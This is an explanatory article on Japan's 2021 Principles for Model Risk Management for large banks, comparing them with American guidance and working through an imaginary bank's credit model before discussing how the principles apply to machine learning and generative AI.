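# Japan's Principles for Model Risk Management and their application to AI

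## Model risk and the origins of the 2021 Principles

The Principles for Model Risk Management are eight principles on how Japan's largest banks should handle the risk that a model they rely on is wrong or misused. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japan's banks, securities firms and insurers, published them on 12 November 2021. They cover every kind of model, from formulas for pricing derivatives to machine-learning systems that screen payments for fraud. The FSA based them on SR 11-7, guidance that two American regulators issued in 2011. American regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

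### What a model is and how it goes wrong

Banks use models for judgements that are needed too often or too quickly for people to make one by one. A pricing model values a contract that nobody is currently trading. A credit-scoring model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and repayment record, and a fraud-detection model flags card payments that look unlike the customer's usual ones. Each model applies a theory or an assumption to data, and somebody at the bank acts on the result.

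Japan's FSA, in *Principles for Model Risk Management* (2021), defines a model as a quantitative process, or a system of such processes, that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into outputs such as estimates, forecasts, scores or classifications. It defines model risk as "the potential for adverse consequences resulting from misinformed decision making" when the model behind the decision was inappropriate or misused. This risk arises either when a model contains a fundamental error that makes its output inaccurate for its intended use, or when a bank uses a sound model for another purpose or beyond its limits. For example, a credit score that treats a missing income figure as zero contains an error. A bank could also lose a lot of money by applying a score built on salaried mortgage borrowers to small shopkeepers, even if the score contains no error.

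A bank can also come to misuse a model without changing anything, because customers and markets move away from the conditions the model was fitted to. The FSA's example in 2021 was the Covid-19 pandemic, which had shown that past patterns need not hold. One commenter on the draft thought the two causes left a gap, since a model's limits alone can cause a bank problems, without any error or improper use. The FSA replied, in *コメントの概要及びコメントに対する金融庁の考え方* (its summary of the comments, with answers), that using a model beyond its limits already counts as misuse. It agreed with another commenter that no bank can eliminate model risk and that the aim is to reduce it to a level the bank can tolerate.

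The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, in March 2023 illustrates model risk well, though it came too late to influence the Principles. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and it used a model to measure that exposure. Drawing on the Federal Reserve's review of the collapse, the FSA notes that the bank did not backtest the model, that is, compare its past forecasts with what then happened. The FSA also notes that in 2022 the bank changed the model's assumptions without good grounds, which made the risk look smaller although the bonds were the same. A run by depositors brought down the bank, and a better model alone would not have stopped it. But the obvious safeguard against the change in assumptions was an independent reviewer with the power to refuse it, and most of the Principles concern safeguards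 like this.

The FSA also had reason to care about model errors because their effects can extend beyond any one bank. If many banks use models that underestimate the same risk, that risk builds up across the market until prices suddenly reverse. Capital rules also let some banks calculate their own requirements with internal models, so an error in those models makes the supervisor's figures wrong as well as the bank's.

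### From the 2008 crisis to the final text

Because of those capital rules, supervisors were checking some bank models long before they turned their attention to all of them. According to the FSA, the need for comprehensive model risk management became clear after the 2008 financial crisis. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its letter number, SR 11-7. It expanded on earlier guidance, which had concentrated on validation, the independent check of a model, to cover how banks develop, use and govern models as well. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied it to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and complexity.

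Japan had no equivalent of SR 11-7 for the next ten years. One commenter on the FSA's draft had worked in New York for about a year and a half in 2018 and 2019 and attended industry seminars on managing the risk of AI and machine-learning models. Speakers and participants repeatedly said that banks should apply the principles of SR 11-7 to those models too, and the commenter was alarmed that Japanese finance had no such guideline. Another commenter asked why the FSA had suddenly produced the sort of principles that were in fashion a decade earlier. The FSA answered that large institutions in Japan and abroad had been building model risk frameworks since the financial crisis, that it had been examining and discussing those at the major Japanese firms, and that it now wanted to improve practice further. By that account, much of what the Principles contain was already familiar to the biggest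 banks from their discussions with the FSA.

The consultation ran from 25 June to 26 July 2021 and drew 87 comments from 61 individuals and organisations, according to the FSA's announcement, *FSA publishes an English translation of Principles for Model Risk Management*. The final text covers fewer firms than the draft and, at least on paper, more models. The FSA's *Principles for Model Risk Management (Consultation Document)* (2021) included a fourth group of firms, those that matter for market integrity, such as brokers that give high-speed traders a large volume of market access. Commenters asked how a firm would know it belonged to this group and which risks the FSA had in mind. The FSA dropped the group and said it would keep studying the matter.

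The draft had asked firms to manage the risk of all models "as long as the models present material risk". The final text omits the word "material" from that sentence. A bank may still start with its riskiest models and add the others later, but it can no longer leave a model out of the framework because its risk is small.

The commenters who brought up AI mostly asked how far this breadth extends. One doubted that a phishing email filter bought as a package belonged under model risk management. The FSA left it to the bank to judge from the details of the method. A second listed speech recognition, fingerprint matching, face recognition and the choice of which advertisement to show. The commenter wrote that these use machine learning, but that their errors may be tolerable or a person checks the result, and asked whether banks could limit the work to models that matter to management. The FSA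 said no. The bank must identify such models, enter them in its model inventory (the firm-wide record of models) and give each a risk rating, after which it may treat the low-risk ones lightly. A third pointed out that auditors had begun to use AI and proposed adding audit firms to the scope. The FSA noted the proposal but did not take it up.

So the FSA neither exempted AI in 2021 nor made special provision for it. The final text mentions machine learning and artificial intelligence only as background, as techniques that newer models often use.

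### Which firms the Principles cover, and how far they bind

The Principles apply to global systemically important banks headquartered in Japan, meaning banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. These are the three "megabank" groups, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui. The Principles also apply to the domestic systemically important banks that the FSA designates, and to the Japanese subsidiaries of foreign global banks if the FSA has approved one of their models for regulatory purposes. The FSA chose these firms for their size, because their model failures would do the most harm to the financial system.

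Several commenters found this scope too narrow. One pointed out that large regional banks also use forward-looking provisioning models and value derivatives, and another saw no reason to exempt any bank. Others wanted to add insurers, model vendors, the Bank of Japan and the FSA itself. The FSA replied that it had no specific plans to extend the scope, that it had written the Principles with banks and securities firms in mind, and that insurers already had supervisory guidelines on their risk models. It wanted control of vendor models to come first from the banks that use them. It said that firms outside the scope should still manage their model risk, and that it would be good for them to build a framework voluntarily. The FSA expected to revise the Principles if it extended the scope, but warned that it might ask individual firms for improvements before then.

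The FSA chose principles, which describe what a bank should achieve and leave much of the method open, over rules, which prescribe actions that a supervisor can check. It did so because practice was still evolving and no single approach would fit every firm. It looks more at whether a bank's framework works as a whole than at compliance with each element. There is no common deadline, and when asked about penalties for banks that fell short, the FSA said it did not envisage any uniform administrative response on that ground alone and would pursue improvement through dialogue.

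This leaves banks a good deal of discretion. A bank may define a model more narrowly than the FSA does, but if its definition is much narrower, it has to give a reasonable explanation. One commenter warned that a firm with inadequate records could simply insist that it had documented everything, especially now that the FSA was less feared than it used to be. The FSA responded by adding a standard to the text that records must be detailed enough for their purpose. Whether a bank meets that standard is still a matter of judgement, so much depends on how strictly the FSA applies it. The covered banks have reason to take the FSA seriously, because it also decides whether they may use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

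### The Principles beside SR 11-7

The FSA does not name SR 11-7 in the Principles, and it told a commenter that its definitions drew on general practice at financial institutions. But the Principles clearly resemble SR 11-7, and both documents list the same two causes of model risk in nearly the same words.

The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC said this depends on incentives, competence and influence, so a reviewer needs some distance from the developers, enough technical skill to question their work, and enough standing to get changes made. The FSA calls it "effective review and challenge". Both texts call for independent validation before a model goes into use and again later, and allow developers to do part of that work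 if an independent party reviews it. The FSA also kept the model inventory, which the consultancy Patomak lists among the pillars of the 2011 guidance in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

The FSA departs from the American text mostly in how it divides up the work. It bases its document on three lines of defence, a scheme that banks already use for other risks. The first line is the people who own, build or use a model. The second line controls the risk by maintaining the framework and validating models independently, and it can restrict or reject their use. Internal audit is the third line and assesses whether the framework as a whole is effective. For a credit-scoring model, the lending department and its modellers would be the first line, a separate model risk unit would be the second, and the auditors would check whether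 that unit is doing its job. The FSA accepts that complete separation is not always practicable, and it confirmed in reply to a commenter that it cares more about real challenge than about a formal division of departments.

The FSA also gives each stage in a model's life its own principle, whereas SR 11-7 has three broad parts on development and use, validation, and governance. The difference is partly one of layout, but it also shifts some duties. SR 11-7 treats ongoing monitoring, the regular check that a model in use still performs as intended, as one of the three core elements of validation. The FSA makes it a separate principle and typically assigns it to the first line, while the second line periodically revalidates the model. The Japanese text is looser on timing. The American agencies wanted each model reviewed at least once a year, while the FSA sets no interval and lets banks revalidate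 low-risk models only when something has changed.

The definitions of a model differ in small ways and in one larger one.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | The Principles (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| The thing defined | a quantitative method, system or approach | a quantitative process, or a system of them |
| What it applies | statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | theories and assumptions, with no field named |
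| What it produces | quantitative estimates | outputs such as estimates, forecasts, scores or classifications |
| Qualitative inputs, or inputs from expert judgement | allowed | allowed |
| Qualitative outputs | not allowed | allowed, wholly or in part |

The difference in the last row matters most. SR 11-7 allows qualitative inputs "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". The FSA's definition has no such condition and expressly includes processes whose outputs are wholly or partly qualitative. For example, a program might read a company's accounts and return the words "watch closely" or "no concern". Under the Japanese definition, it is a model if the process inside it is quantitative. An American bank could have argued that it was not a model, although that argument is weak if the program first calculates a probability of default. In practice the gap was narrower than the wording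 suggests, because the American agencies added in a footnote that banks should also keep a rigorous control process over more qualitative approaches. The gap is wider for language models because their output is prose.

### The American guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes SR 26-2 as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

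The new definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is narrower than both older ones. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, and its output must still be a quantitative estimate. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2021, a commenter had asked the FSA for a similar exemption for simple calculations. The FSA answered that a bank should consider whether the algorithm's purpose is to estimate or predict something, not whether it is simple.

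The American agencies also loosened the guidance itself. They dropped the annual review and now judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model risk management. The FSA did not go that far, ruling out automatic penalties but keeping the right to tell a bank that its framework is not good enough.

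The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider both novel and fast-changing. The agencies left each bank to choose controls for these systems through its own risk management. Other AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, remains within scope. According to the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

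The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the current US administration's term for AI in general. The OCC (2026) considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC suggests grading each use by the consequences of failure, the autonomy of the system and the degree of human oversight, with less emphasis on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Model risk management plays a small part in the framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework treats some model risk management principles as potentially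 instructive, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work open to adjustment. The firm adds that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

Japan is therefore now closer to the American approach of 2011 than the United States is, which could matter for foreign banks' Japanese subsidiaries. The FSA told commenters in 2021 that these subsidiaries must have controls equivalent to the Principles over the models they use, and must make up locally for any deficiency in the group's model risk management. If an American group trims its framework to fit SR 26-2, its Tokyo subsidiary may still have to keep an inventory of models that head office no longer counts.

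## The eight principles and how banks carry them out

The inventory is one of several records that the FSA expects a covered bank to keep. Principle 1 covers governance, Principles 2 to 6 cover a model's life from identification to retirement, and the last two cover bought-in models and internal audit. In December 2024 the FSA described how the covered firms had put the principles into practice in its Progress Report, *金融機関のモデル・リスク管理の高度化に向けたプログレスレポート(2024)* (2024). The FSA names no firms and usually writes that many or some of them follow a practice, without giving numbers, so the report is a better guide to the kinds of practice than to how common each one is.

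An ordinary model shows how the principles fit together. The bank in this example and all its figures are imaginary. It lends to small companies and uses a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, to predict which borrowers will default within a year:

z = −5 + 2 × (debt ÷ annual sales) + 0.8 × (late payments in the past year)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

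A company whose debt equals half its annual sales, with no late payments, has z = −4 and a default probability of 1.8%. Two late payments raise z to −2.4 and the probability to 8.3%. The bank turns down applicants whose default probability is above 5%. It also uses the forecasts to set its provisions, the money it puts aside for expected losses. The average forecast across its 20,000 loans of ¥10 million each is 2%, or 400 defaults a year. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, it should expect to lose ¥2 billion a year.

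### Governance

Under Principle 1, the board and senior management are responsible for the framework. The board can delegate running it but must still receive regular reports on the bank's overall model risk and on whether staff follow the policies. The FSA also wants written policies for every stage and an owner for each model, meaning a first-line unit or person responsible for its use and performance. At the example bank, the small-business lending department owns the default model, and a model risk unit in the risk division checks it as the second line.

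The framework has to cover the whole group, which for a megabank includes trust banks, brokers and foreign subsidiaries. The FSA found that many firms therefore began with a survey of every model in the group. They then built controls in the core banks, trust banks and securities companies before turning to smaller subsidiaries. Many set up a specialised model risk unit, while some gave the work to risk staff who already had other duties. Some boards received a heat map, a table that counts the group's models by level of risk and state of controls. Managing models globally was harder, and some firms struggled with language, time differences and the need to understand each country's regulations.

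### Identification, inventory and risk rating

The first line normally identifies its own models, and the second line decides what counts as a model. A department may want to avoid checks by calling its model a spreadsheet, so it should not make the final decision. Many firms sent their departments and subsidiaries a questionnaire with a flowchart or checklist to make the answers less subjective.

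The second line manages a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development and recently retired. Groups commonly hold several hundred models, and some hold more than 1,000. Pricing models make up a large share because firms design them product by product. A typical entry gives the model's purpose, owner, inputs, assumptions, known weaknesses and risk rating, the dates of past and coming checks, and any connected models. If the example bank's default forecasts also feed its stress test, an error in the forecasts will distort the test too. Rating each model separately would miss this combined risk, which the FSA also asks firms to consider.

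No bank can check 1,000 models with equal care. Under the FSA's risk-based approach, the rating decides how often and how thoroughly the bank checks each one. Firms often combine two measures, impact and complexity. Impact depends on the model's purpose (a legal or accounting requirement counts for more), on the sums involved and, where nobody can put a figure on it, on the likely effect on customers and reputation. Many firms set thresholds for the sums as a share of profit or assets, and some consulted their auditors about the level. Complexity rises with advanced mathematics, layered assumptions and thin or unreliable data. Most firms have three or four grades. The example bank uses this grid, in which grade 1 brings the strictest checks:

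| Complexity | Very high impact | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bank earns ¥40 billion a year, so the ¥2 billion of expected losses equals 5% of profit. Its rules treat anything from 3% to 10% as high impact. The model is a simple regression, so its complexity is low, and the combination of high impact and low complexity puts it in grade 2. The bank does not treat the model lightly despite its simplicity, because a modest error in the forecast would still cost a lot of money.

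At many firms the second line reviews model risk ratings at least once a year. Some review the ratings of pricing models quarterly when the bank's holdings approach or pass a threshold. Some firms let staff use judgement to adjust a rating by no more than one step, a limit meant to stop them from moving an inconvenient model to the lowest rating.

### Development

Principle 3 requires a model to be documented and tested before use. The documentation must explain the model's methods, assumptions and weaknesses in enough detail for an independent expert to understand how it works. The first line tests the model and records the results.

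The example bank's developers fit their regression to loans from 2012 to 2021 and test it on loans from 2022. The model forecasts 380 defaults for that year, and 395 occur. The developers also pair every borrower who defaulted with every borrower who did not. In 76% of these pairs, the model had given the defaulter the higher probability of default, so it ranks borrowers fairly well. In the document, they list as a weakness that the model has no input for interest costs and that all the data come from years when Japanese interest rates were close to zero.

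Many firms now prescribe the headings of the model document, and some provide a template. Many told the FSA that writing documents for older models that had none took more work than they had expected, and some saved effort by reusing old system specifications. Some firms document every model in full, while others write only a few lines in the inventory for low-rated models.

### Approval

Under Principle 4, the second line must validate and approve a model before the bank officially uses it or makes a material change to it. The second line can approve the model, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a limit on its use. It must approve the model again after each periodic revalidation.

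The model risk unit at the example bank is uneasy about the missing interest costs, though it has no evidence yet that they matter. It approves the model provided the lending department tracks floating-rate loans separately from fixed-rate ones and reports to the unit if actual defaults exceed the forecast by more than 25%.

A bank may also use a model without approval, but only temporarily, in proportion to the model's risk and under strict second-line control. After an earthquake, the example bank might need to use its model on emergency loans before it has been validated for them. The second line could permit this for three months if a loan officer reviews every decision. The FSA found that some Japanese securities firms had written rules for transitional and emergency approvals. Without such rules, a bank could keep renewing an emergency approval.

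### Ongoing monitoring

Two years later, interest rates have risen, and 560 of the example bank's borrowers default in a year instead of the forecast 400. If defaults were independent, the count would typically vary by about 20 from year to year, so an excess of 160 would be very unlikely to be chance. The real variation is larger because companies tend to fail together in bad years, but the 40% excess is well past the limit the second line set.

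Principle 5 makes the first line responsible for noticing this. The lending department finds that the model still ranks borrowers almost as well as before, with the defaulter scoring higher in 75% of pairs. The level of the forecasts is what has gone wrong, and the separate tracking shows where:

| Loans | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 160 | 170 |
| Floating rate | 240 | 390 |
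| All | 400 | 560 |

The department reports the breach to the model risk unit and has loan officers review floating-rate applications by hand while it looks for a remedy. It also warns the finance department that provisions may be ¥0.8 billion too low.

Monitoring has found similar problems at real firms. The Progress Report describes a model for measuring credit losses in which backtesting showed some of the parameters to be inappropriate. It also describes a model for calculating income from bonds, which a sharp rise in US interest rates showed to need refinement. The FSA expects more such problems because the Bank of Japan began raising rates in 2024. It singles out core deposit models, which estimate how much money depositors will leave in the bank for a long time, because firms built them on data from years when customers had little reason to move their money.

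Many firms set the frequency of monitoring separately for each model, and many have the second line review the monitoring plans and results. Some require a yearly check of outputs even for low-rated models. Others let the owners of those models skip monitoring, reasoning that the bank still reviews the rating. That review is a limited safeguard because a rating mostly measures a model's importance, and an unimportant model can go wrong for years without its rating changing.

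### Validation

Principle 6 covers validation, which gives the second line its evidence for approving a model. Validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions, how the bank uses it, and the first line's monitoring. Where possible, they compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Separate reporting lines or pay incentives should keep validators independent of the developers. If they find a material deficiency, the second line can require a remedy, such as restricting or suspending the model.

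The example model is due for revalidation every three years, but the model risk unit brings the date forward. The developers propose to raise the constant in the formula from −5 to about −4.65, which raises every forecast by roughly 40% and makes the total match the actual number of defaults. The validators object because the model would then forecast about 224 defaults among fixed-rate borrowers, where 170 occurred, and 336 among floating-rate borrowers, where 390 occurred. The bank would refuse sound fixed-rate customers and still lend too freely to floating-rate ones.

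So the second line rejects the change and asks for a new version with interest costs as an input. Until that version is ready, the bank may not use the model to approve floating-rate loans automatically, and it must add ¥0.8 billion to its provisions. The unit also moves the model up one step to grade 1. The new version is a material change, so it has to go through testing, validation and approval like the original.

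Validators at the covered firms have raised similar objections. At one firm, they found that a value-at-risk model, which estimates the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed, did not fully reflect changes in the portfolio's duration (its sensitivity to interest rates). It also relied on an index containing different products from those the firm mostly held. They asked for closer monitoring, including backtesting, and had the weaknesses recorded in the model document. Elsewhere, validators criticised a property-price model because its developers had not properly analysed the correlations between its inputs. They asked the developers to consider revising it and to test its accuracy regularly. A model's developers can easily overlook such weaknesses. The FSA does not report how much money these weaknesses could have cost the firms.

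Many firms revalidate models with high risk ratings at least every two or three years, and those with low ratings every four or five years or irregularly. Some revalidate low-rated models only when monitoring finds a problem or conditions change sharply. This saves validators' time but depends heavily on the first line to report problems.

### Vendor products and external resources

Suppose the example bank had bought its default model from a company that refused to disclose the formula. The bank could still compare the model's forecasts with the defaults in its own loan records. But it might not know that the model ignores interest costs, and it could not add them itself. Under Principle 7, the bank would still have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The FSA suggests choosing vendors carefully, pressing them for information, validating the model with whatever information is available,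 and planning for the product becoming unavailable.

Some firms told the FSA that their vendors gave them enough information, so they treated vendor and in-house models alike. Others have special rules for vendor models. When information is lacking, these firms may accept the vendor's test results in place of their own monitoring or validation, on conditions such as checking the outputs and confirming that they use the model as the vendor intended. This is a sensible compromise for a minor model, but for an important one it leaves the bank relying on tests by a company with an interest in the result. One foreign global bank does better by obtaining the vendor's documentation in the bank's own template.

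Principle 7 also covers outside help with model risk management itself. Many firms use or plan to use consultants to set up their frameworks or validate older models, and hope to bring the work in-house eventually. The bank must understand and evaluate what the consultants produce, so it needs its own expertise.

### Internal audit

Under Principle 8, internal auditors report their findings on the framework to the board or one of its committees. At the example bank, they would check, for example, when the excess defaults first became visible, but they would not build a rival default model. If the quarterly figures had passed the 25% limit in June and the lending department reported it only in December, the auditors would want to know why the department waited and why the model risk unit had not asked about the figures.

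Many firms audit or plan to audit both the framework and a sample of individual models. Some have two- or three-year plans that begin with the highest-rated models at the main companies. Many admitted that their auditors needed to learn more about newer kinds of model, including those for compliance.

### Progress since 2021

Before 2021, all the covered firms had some controls, including backtesting, over their most important models, such as those for capital requirements and market risk. But many had no independent validation by the second line, no validation schedule based on risk and no full list of their models. Many also had no controls over newer kinds of model, such as those used to detect money laundering. The firms spent roughly the next two years writing rules, setting up units, surveying models and working through the backlog. According to the FSA, all of them had largely built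 their frameworks and started using them by 2024, although some had yet to rate the models in certain businesses and subsidiaries. All were still working out how to validate AI models.

The main obstacle by then was a shortage of people in both the first and second lines who could validate or monitor models. Without them, the rules have little effect. Firms recruited, hired consultants and reassigned employees. Some let staff work on validation as an internal second job, and some considered having developers validate models that other people had built. The FSA accepts such measures only if they do not weaken the checks, which is hard to ensure when the validator and the developer share a manager.

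The firms said the work had led them to retire models that nobody had used for years and revise others that nobody fully understood. Validators found weaknesses that the first line had missed, and at least one firm got deeper reviews after moving experienced developers into the second line. However, these are the firms' own accounts to their supervisor, and the FSA published no figures on errors or losses before and after the work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it has reduced model risk.

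Banks outside the scope complained instead that the Principles left so much to each firm that some did not know where to begin. The FSA acknowledged in its newsletter, *Access FSA* (2024), that people had found "few clues" on how to build a framework, and it published the Progress Report partly to help them. KPMG (2025), an accounting firm that also advises banks, called the report very useful for firms starting out and consistent with practice at global banks. But the FSA insists that the examples are not a guide to compliance, and its illustration of the impact thresholds shows the percentages only as "XX%". A regional bank can learn from it to set a threshold relative to its profit, but has to work out the level itself.

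Sudo Shunsuke, an FSA official, and Nobutomo Masahiro, a former one, who had worked on the report, gave more direct advice in a trade magazine in March 2025. Giving their own views, they wrote that every bank should at least know which important models it uses, understand their methods and limits, and keep checking their outputs against reality. They also urged banks to recruit and train people with a mathematical background to ease the shortage of staff.

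The FSA has since published little about the covered firms' progress. Its July 2026 report on monitoring banks and other deposit-takers has no chapter on model risk, though the FSA cautions there that leaving a topic out does not make it less important. In its self-evaluation for the year to June 2026, the FSA lists stress tests, group governance and risk data among its work with the large banks, but not model risk management itself. It did continue to examine the methods banks use to calculate their capital requirements, and to monitor those methods after approval. The Progress Report of December 2024 remains the most detailed public account of the wider effort on model risk.

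## Applying the principles to machine learning and generative AI

The example bank's default model is a model by any definition, because it uses a formula to turn two figures into a probability, and the bank can later compare its forecasts with actual defaults. AI systems range from similar formulas to chatbots that write prose, and it is less obvious that the principles fit all of them.

### Which AI systems count as models

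Suppose the bank replaces its regression with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The inputs are still facts about borrowers and the output is still a probability of default, so the new system is clearly a model.

The second case is a language model that summarises internal documents for staff. It gives every possible next word a probability, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. The third is a chatbot that answers customers' questions from the bank's documents. A search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, usually by comparing lists of numbers that represent each text, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

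These two arguably count as models because every step is a calculation, and the FSA's definition allows a qualitative output. Their developers also rely on assumptions, for example that patterns in the training text will hold in new text. In a paper on AI governance, KPMG (2025) argues that AI is one modelling technique among many, and reports that American banks widely took this view under SR 11-7. In the Progress Report, the FSA uses "AI model" for models that use AI, including generative AI.

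One argument against applying the principles to generative AI is that a general assistant has no single intended use. Japan's FSA judges a model's errors "against its intended use" and treats use outside that purpose as one form of misuse, but an employee may use the same summariser for meeting minutes and a loan application. Another argument is that there is no estimate to check. According to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, validators have long relied on models giving stable, repeatable outputs that they can compare with an assumed mathematical truth. They can't check a summary against a later outcome, as they can with a default forecast.

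The second argument is weaker than it looks. The FSA asks for comparison with outcomes only where applicable, and a reviewer can check a summary against a list of facts it should contain. The lack of an intended use is a more serious problem, but the bank can fix it by defining one. A chatbot that may only answer questions about fees and procedures has as clear a purpose as a credit score. That chatbot is therefore a model under the FSA's wording, and so is a summariser with a defined purpose. An assistant that all staff can use for any purpose is hard to classify until the bank decides which uses it permits.

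### What to enter in the inventory

The chatbot consists of a language model, a set of instructions, a collection of documents, a search program and some filters. Even a good language model will quote the wrong fee if the search program supplies last year's price list. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, therefore recommended in a December 2025 report that banks treat the whole pipeline as the unit of risk and that inventories cover the full workflow.

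Risk is better assessed for the whole application than for the language model alone, but it still depends on how the application is used. The FSA's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), its Discussion Paper on AI in finance, gives the example of software that drafts internal approval documents. These drafts can influence lending decisions, and most institutions require a person to take part. Using the same software to draft a seminar invitation requires far less care.

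A sensible inventory would therefore have one entry for each application and use, linked to an entry for the underlying language model. The bank would rate and approve the uses, and the links would show which ones to retest when the language model changes. Examples in the Progress Report show that inventories at covered firms already have a field for connected models, so adding the links would require few changes.

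### What machine learning changes

Even the machine-learning credit score is harder to manage than the regression it replaced, because a validator can see from the regression that two late payments add 1.6 to z, but nobody can read hundreds of trees that way. Banks often use tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The FSA reports that one institution checks its credit model in this way with an outside company's tool.

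British supervisors are sceptical of these tools. In slides for a meeting with banks, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), they warned that the tools assume inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. For example, borrowers with high incomes tend to take larger loans, so a tool may attribute the effect of one input to the other. The slides compare several tools' rankings with the true importance of each input. In one ranking, the input in second place was actually 35th. Validators can still use the tools to find questions to ask about a model, but a plausible ranking is poor evidence that the model is sound.

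Machine learning also depends more heavily on its training data. A flexible method can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the data that will not recur. Developers normally guard against this by holding back some of the data for testing, but the Bank of England points out that this doesn't help if the whole sample is unrepresentative. If the example bank trains its score on customers who applied at branches, the held-back borrowers will be branch customers too, and the bank could not tell from the test how well the score works for people who apply through a new phone app. Sometimes there is too little data. One institution told the FSA that it had shelved a system for detecting money laundering because its own records were not enough to make it accurate.

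Performance can then decay quickly as customers and markets change. The British supervisors thought monitoring every six months might be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. They suggested tracking the combined effect of small changes, since a series of them can alter a model as much as one large change that would have triggered validation. They also suggested preparing an approved fallback model and, in extreme cases, a switch that turns the model off. The example bank could keep its old regression as the fallback. If gradient boosting is only slightly more accurate, the bank might do better to keep using the regression instead.

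Principles 3, 5 and 6 already cover all of this. The bank needs better and more frequent tests, but it still compares forecasts with defaults.

### Four properties of generative AI

The FSA names four properties that distinguish generative AI from conventional AI: it has an extremely wide range of uses, it can produce information that was not in its training data, it can give different outputs for the same input, and outside companies supply the underlying models and update them often. Some institutions told the FSA that their usual methods could not capture all the resulting risks.

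This generality makes Principle 2 hard to apply, because a bank can't rate a system's risk without knowing what people will use it for. The remedy is to approve each use separately. Principle 4 already lets the second line attach restrictions to an approval, so the second line could let the chatbot explain fees but not discuss investments. Financial institutions at the FSA's public-private forum on AI described starting with administrative procedures and moving towards core financial business as they gained experience.

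Generative AI can produce new information, which makes it useful for drafting but also means that a chatbot may state a fee the bank has never charged. This makes the testing in Principle 3 and the validation in Principle 6 harder, because a chatbot's answer can be wrong in many more ways than a credit score, which can only be too high or too low. *Responsible Innovation* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, warns that the usual accuracy measures often miss these hallucinations, which are plausible but incorrect outputs. Validators need tests designed for the particular use. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) includes checks for factual errors, for weaknesses under stressed conditions, and for answers that are correct but unacceptably worded.

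Banks can reduce hallucinations by having the chatbot answer from retrieved documents, cite them, and indicate when it has found nothing. How well this works depends on the quality of the documents. One institution told the FSA that retrieval had not improved accuracy because old internal rules were still in the collection.

The third property, variation between runs, undermines any test that asks each question once. A chatbot may give the right fee on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday with nothing changed, which also makes it harder to tell in ongoing monitoring whether performance has really declined. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose repeated sampling. The tester fixes the question and settings, runs the system many times in fresh sessions, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates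 each group's share. The tester then changes something, such as the wording of the question, and compares the shares before and after:

distance = ½ × the sum of the absolute differences between the shares

Suppose a model answers a question about transfer fees with the right fee in 90% of runs, a referral to staff in 8% and a wrong fee in 2%. When a customer rewords the question, the shares become 80%, 12% and 8%. The distance between the two sets of shares is ½ × (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06) = 0.10, so a tenth of the answers have moved from one group to another. The distance does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and here the bank should worry mainly that wrong fees have become four times as common.

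The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on a supplier's closed model. But it is expensive and can miss rare errors. Even after 300 runs without a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino add that the results hold only for the model, prompt and settings tested.

That last limit matters because of the fourth property. Frequent updates by suppliers make it harder to apply Principle 7, on vendor models, and the rules on material changes in Principles 4 and 6. The second line can't approve a change it only hears about afterwards. A bank can ask the supplier for fixed versions and advance notice, retest each new version before using it, and keep a fallback. According to the Progress Report, some covered firms already write a contingency plan for each vendor model and have the second line approve it, while others that use few vendor models have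 no such rule.

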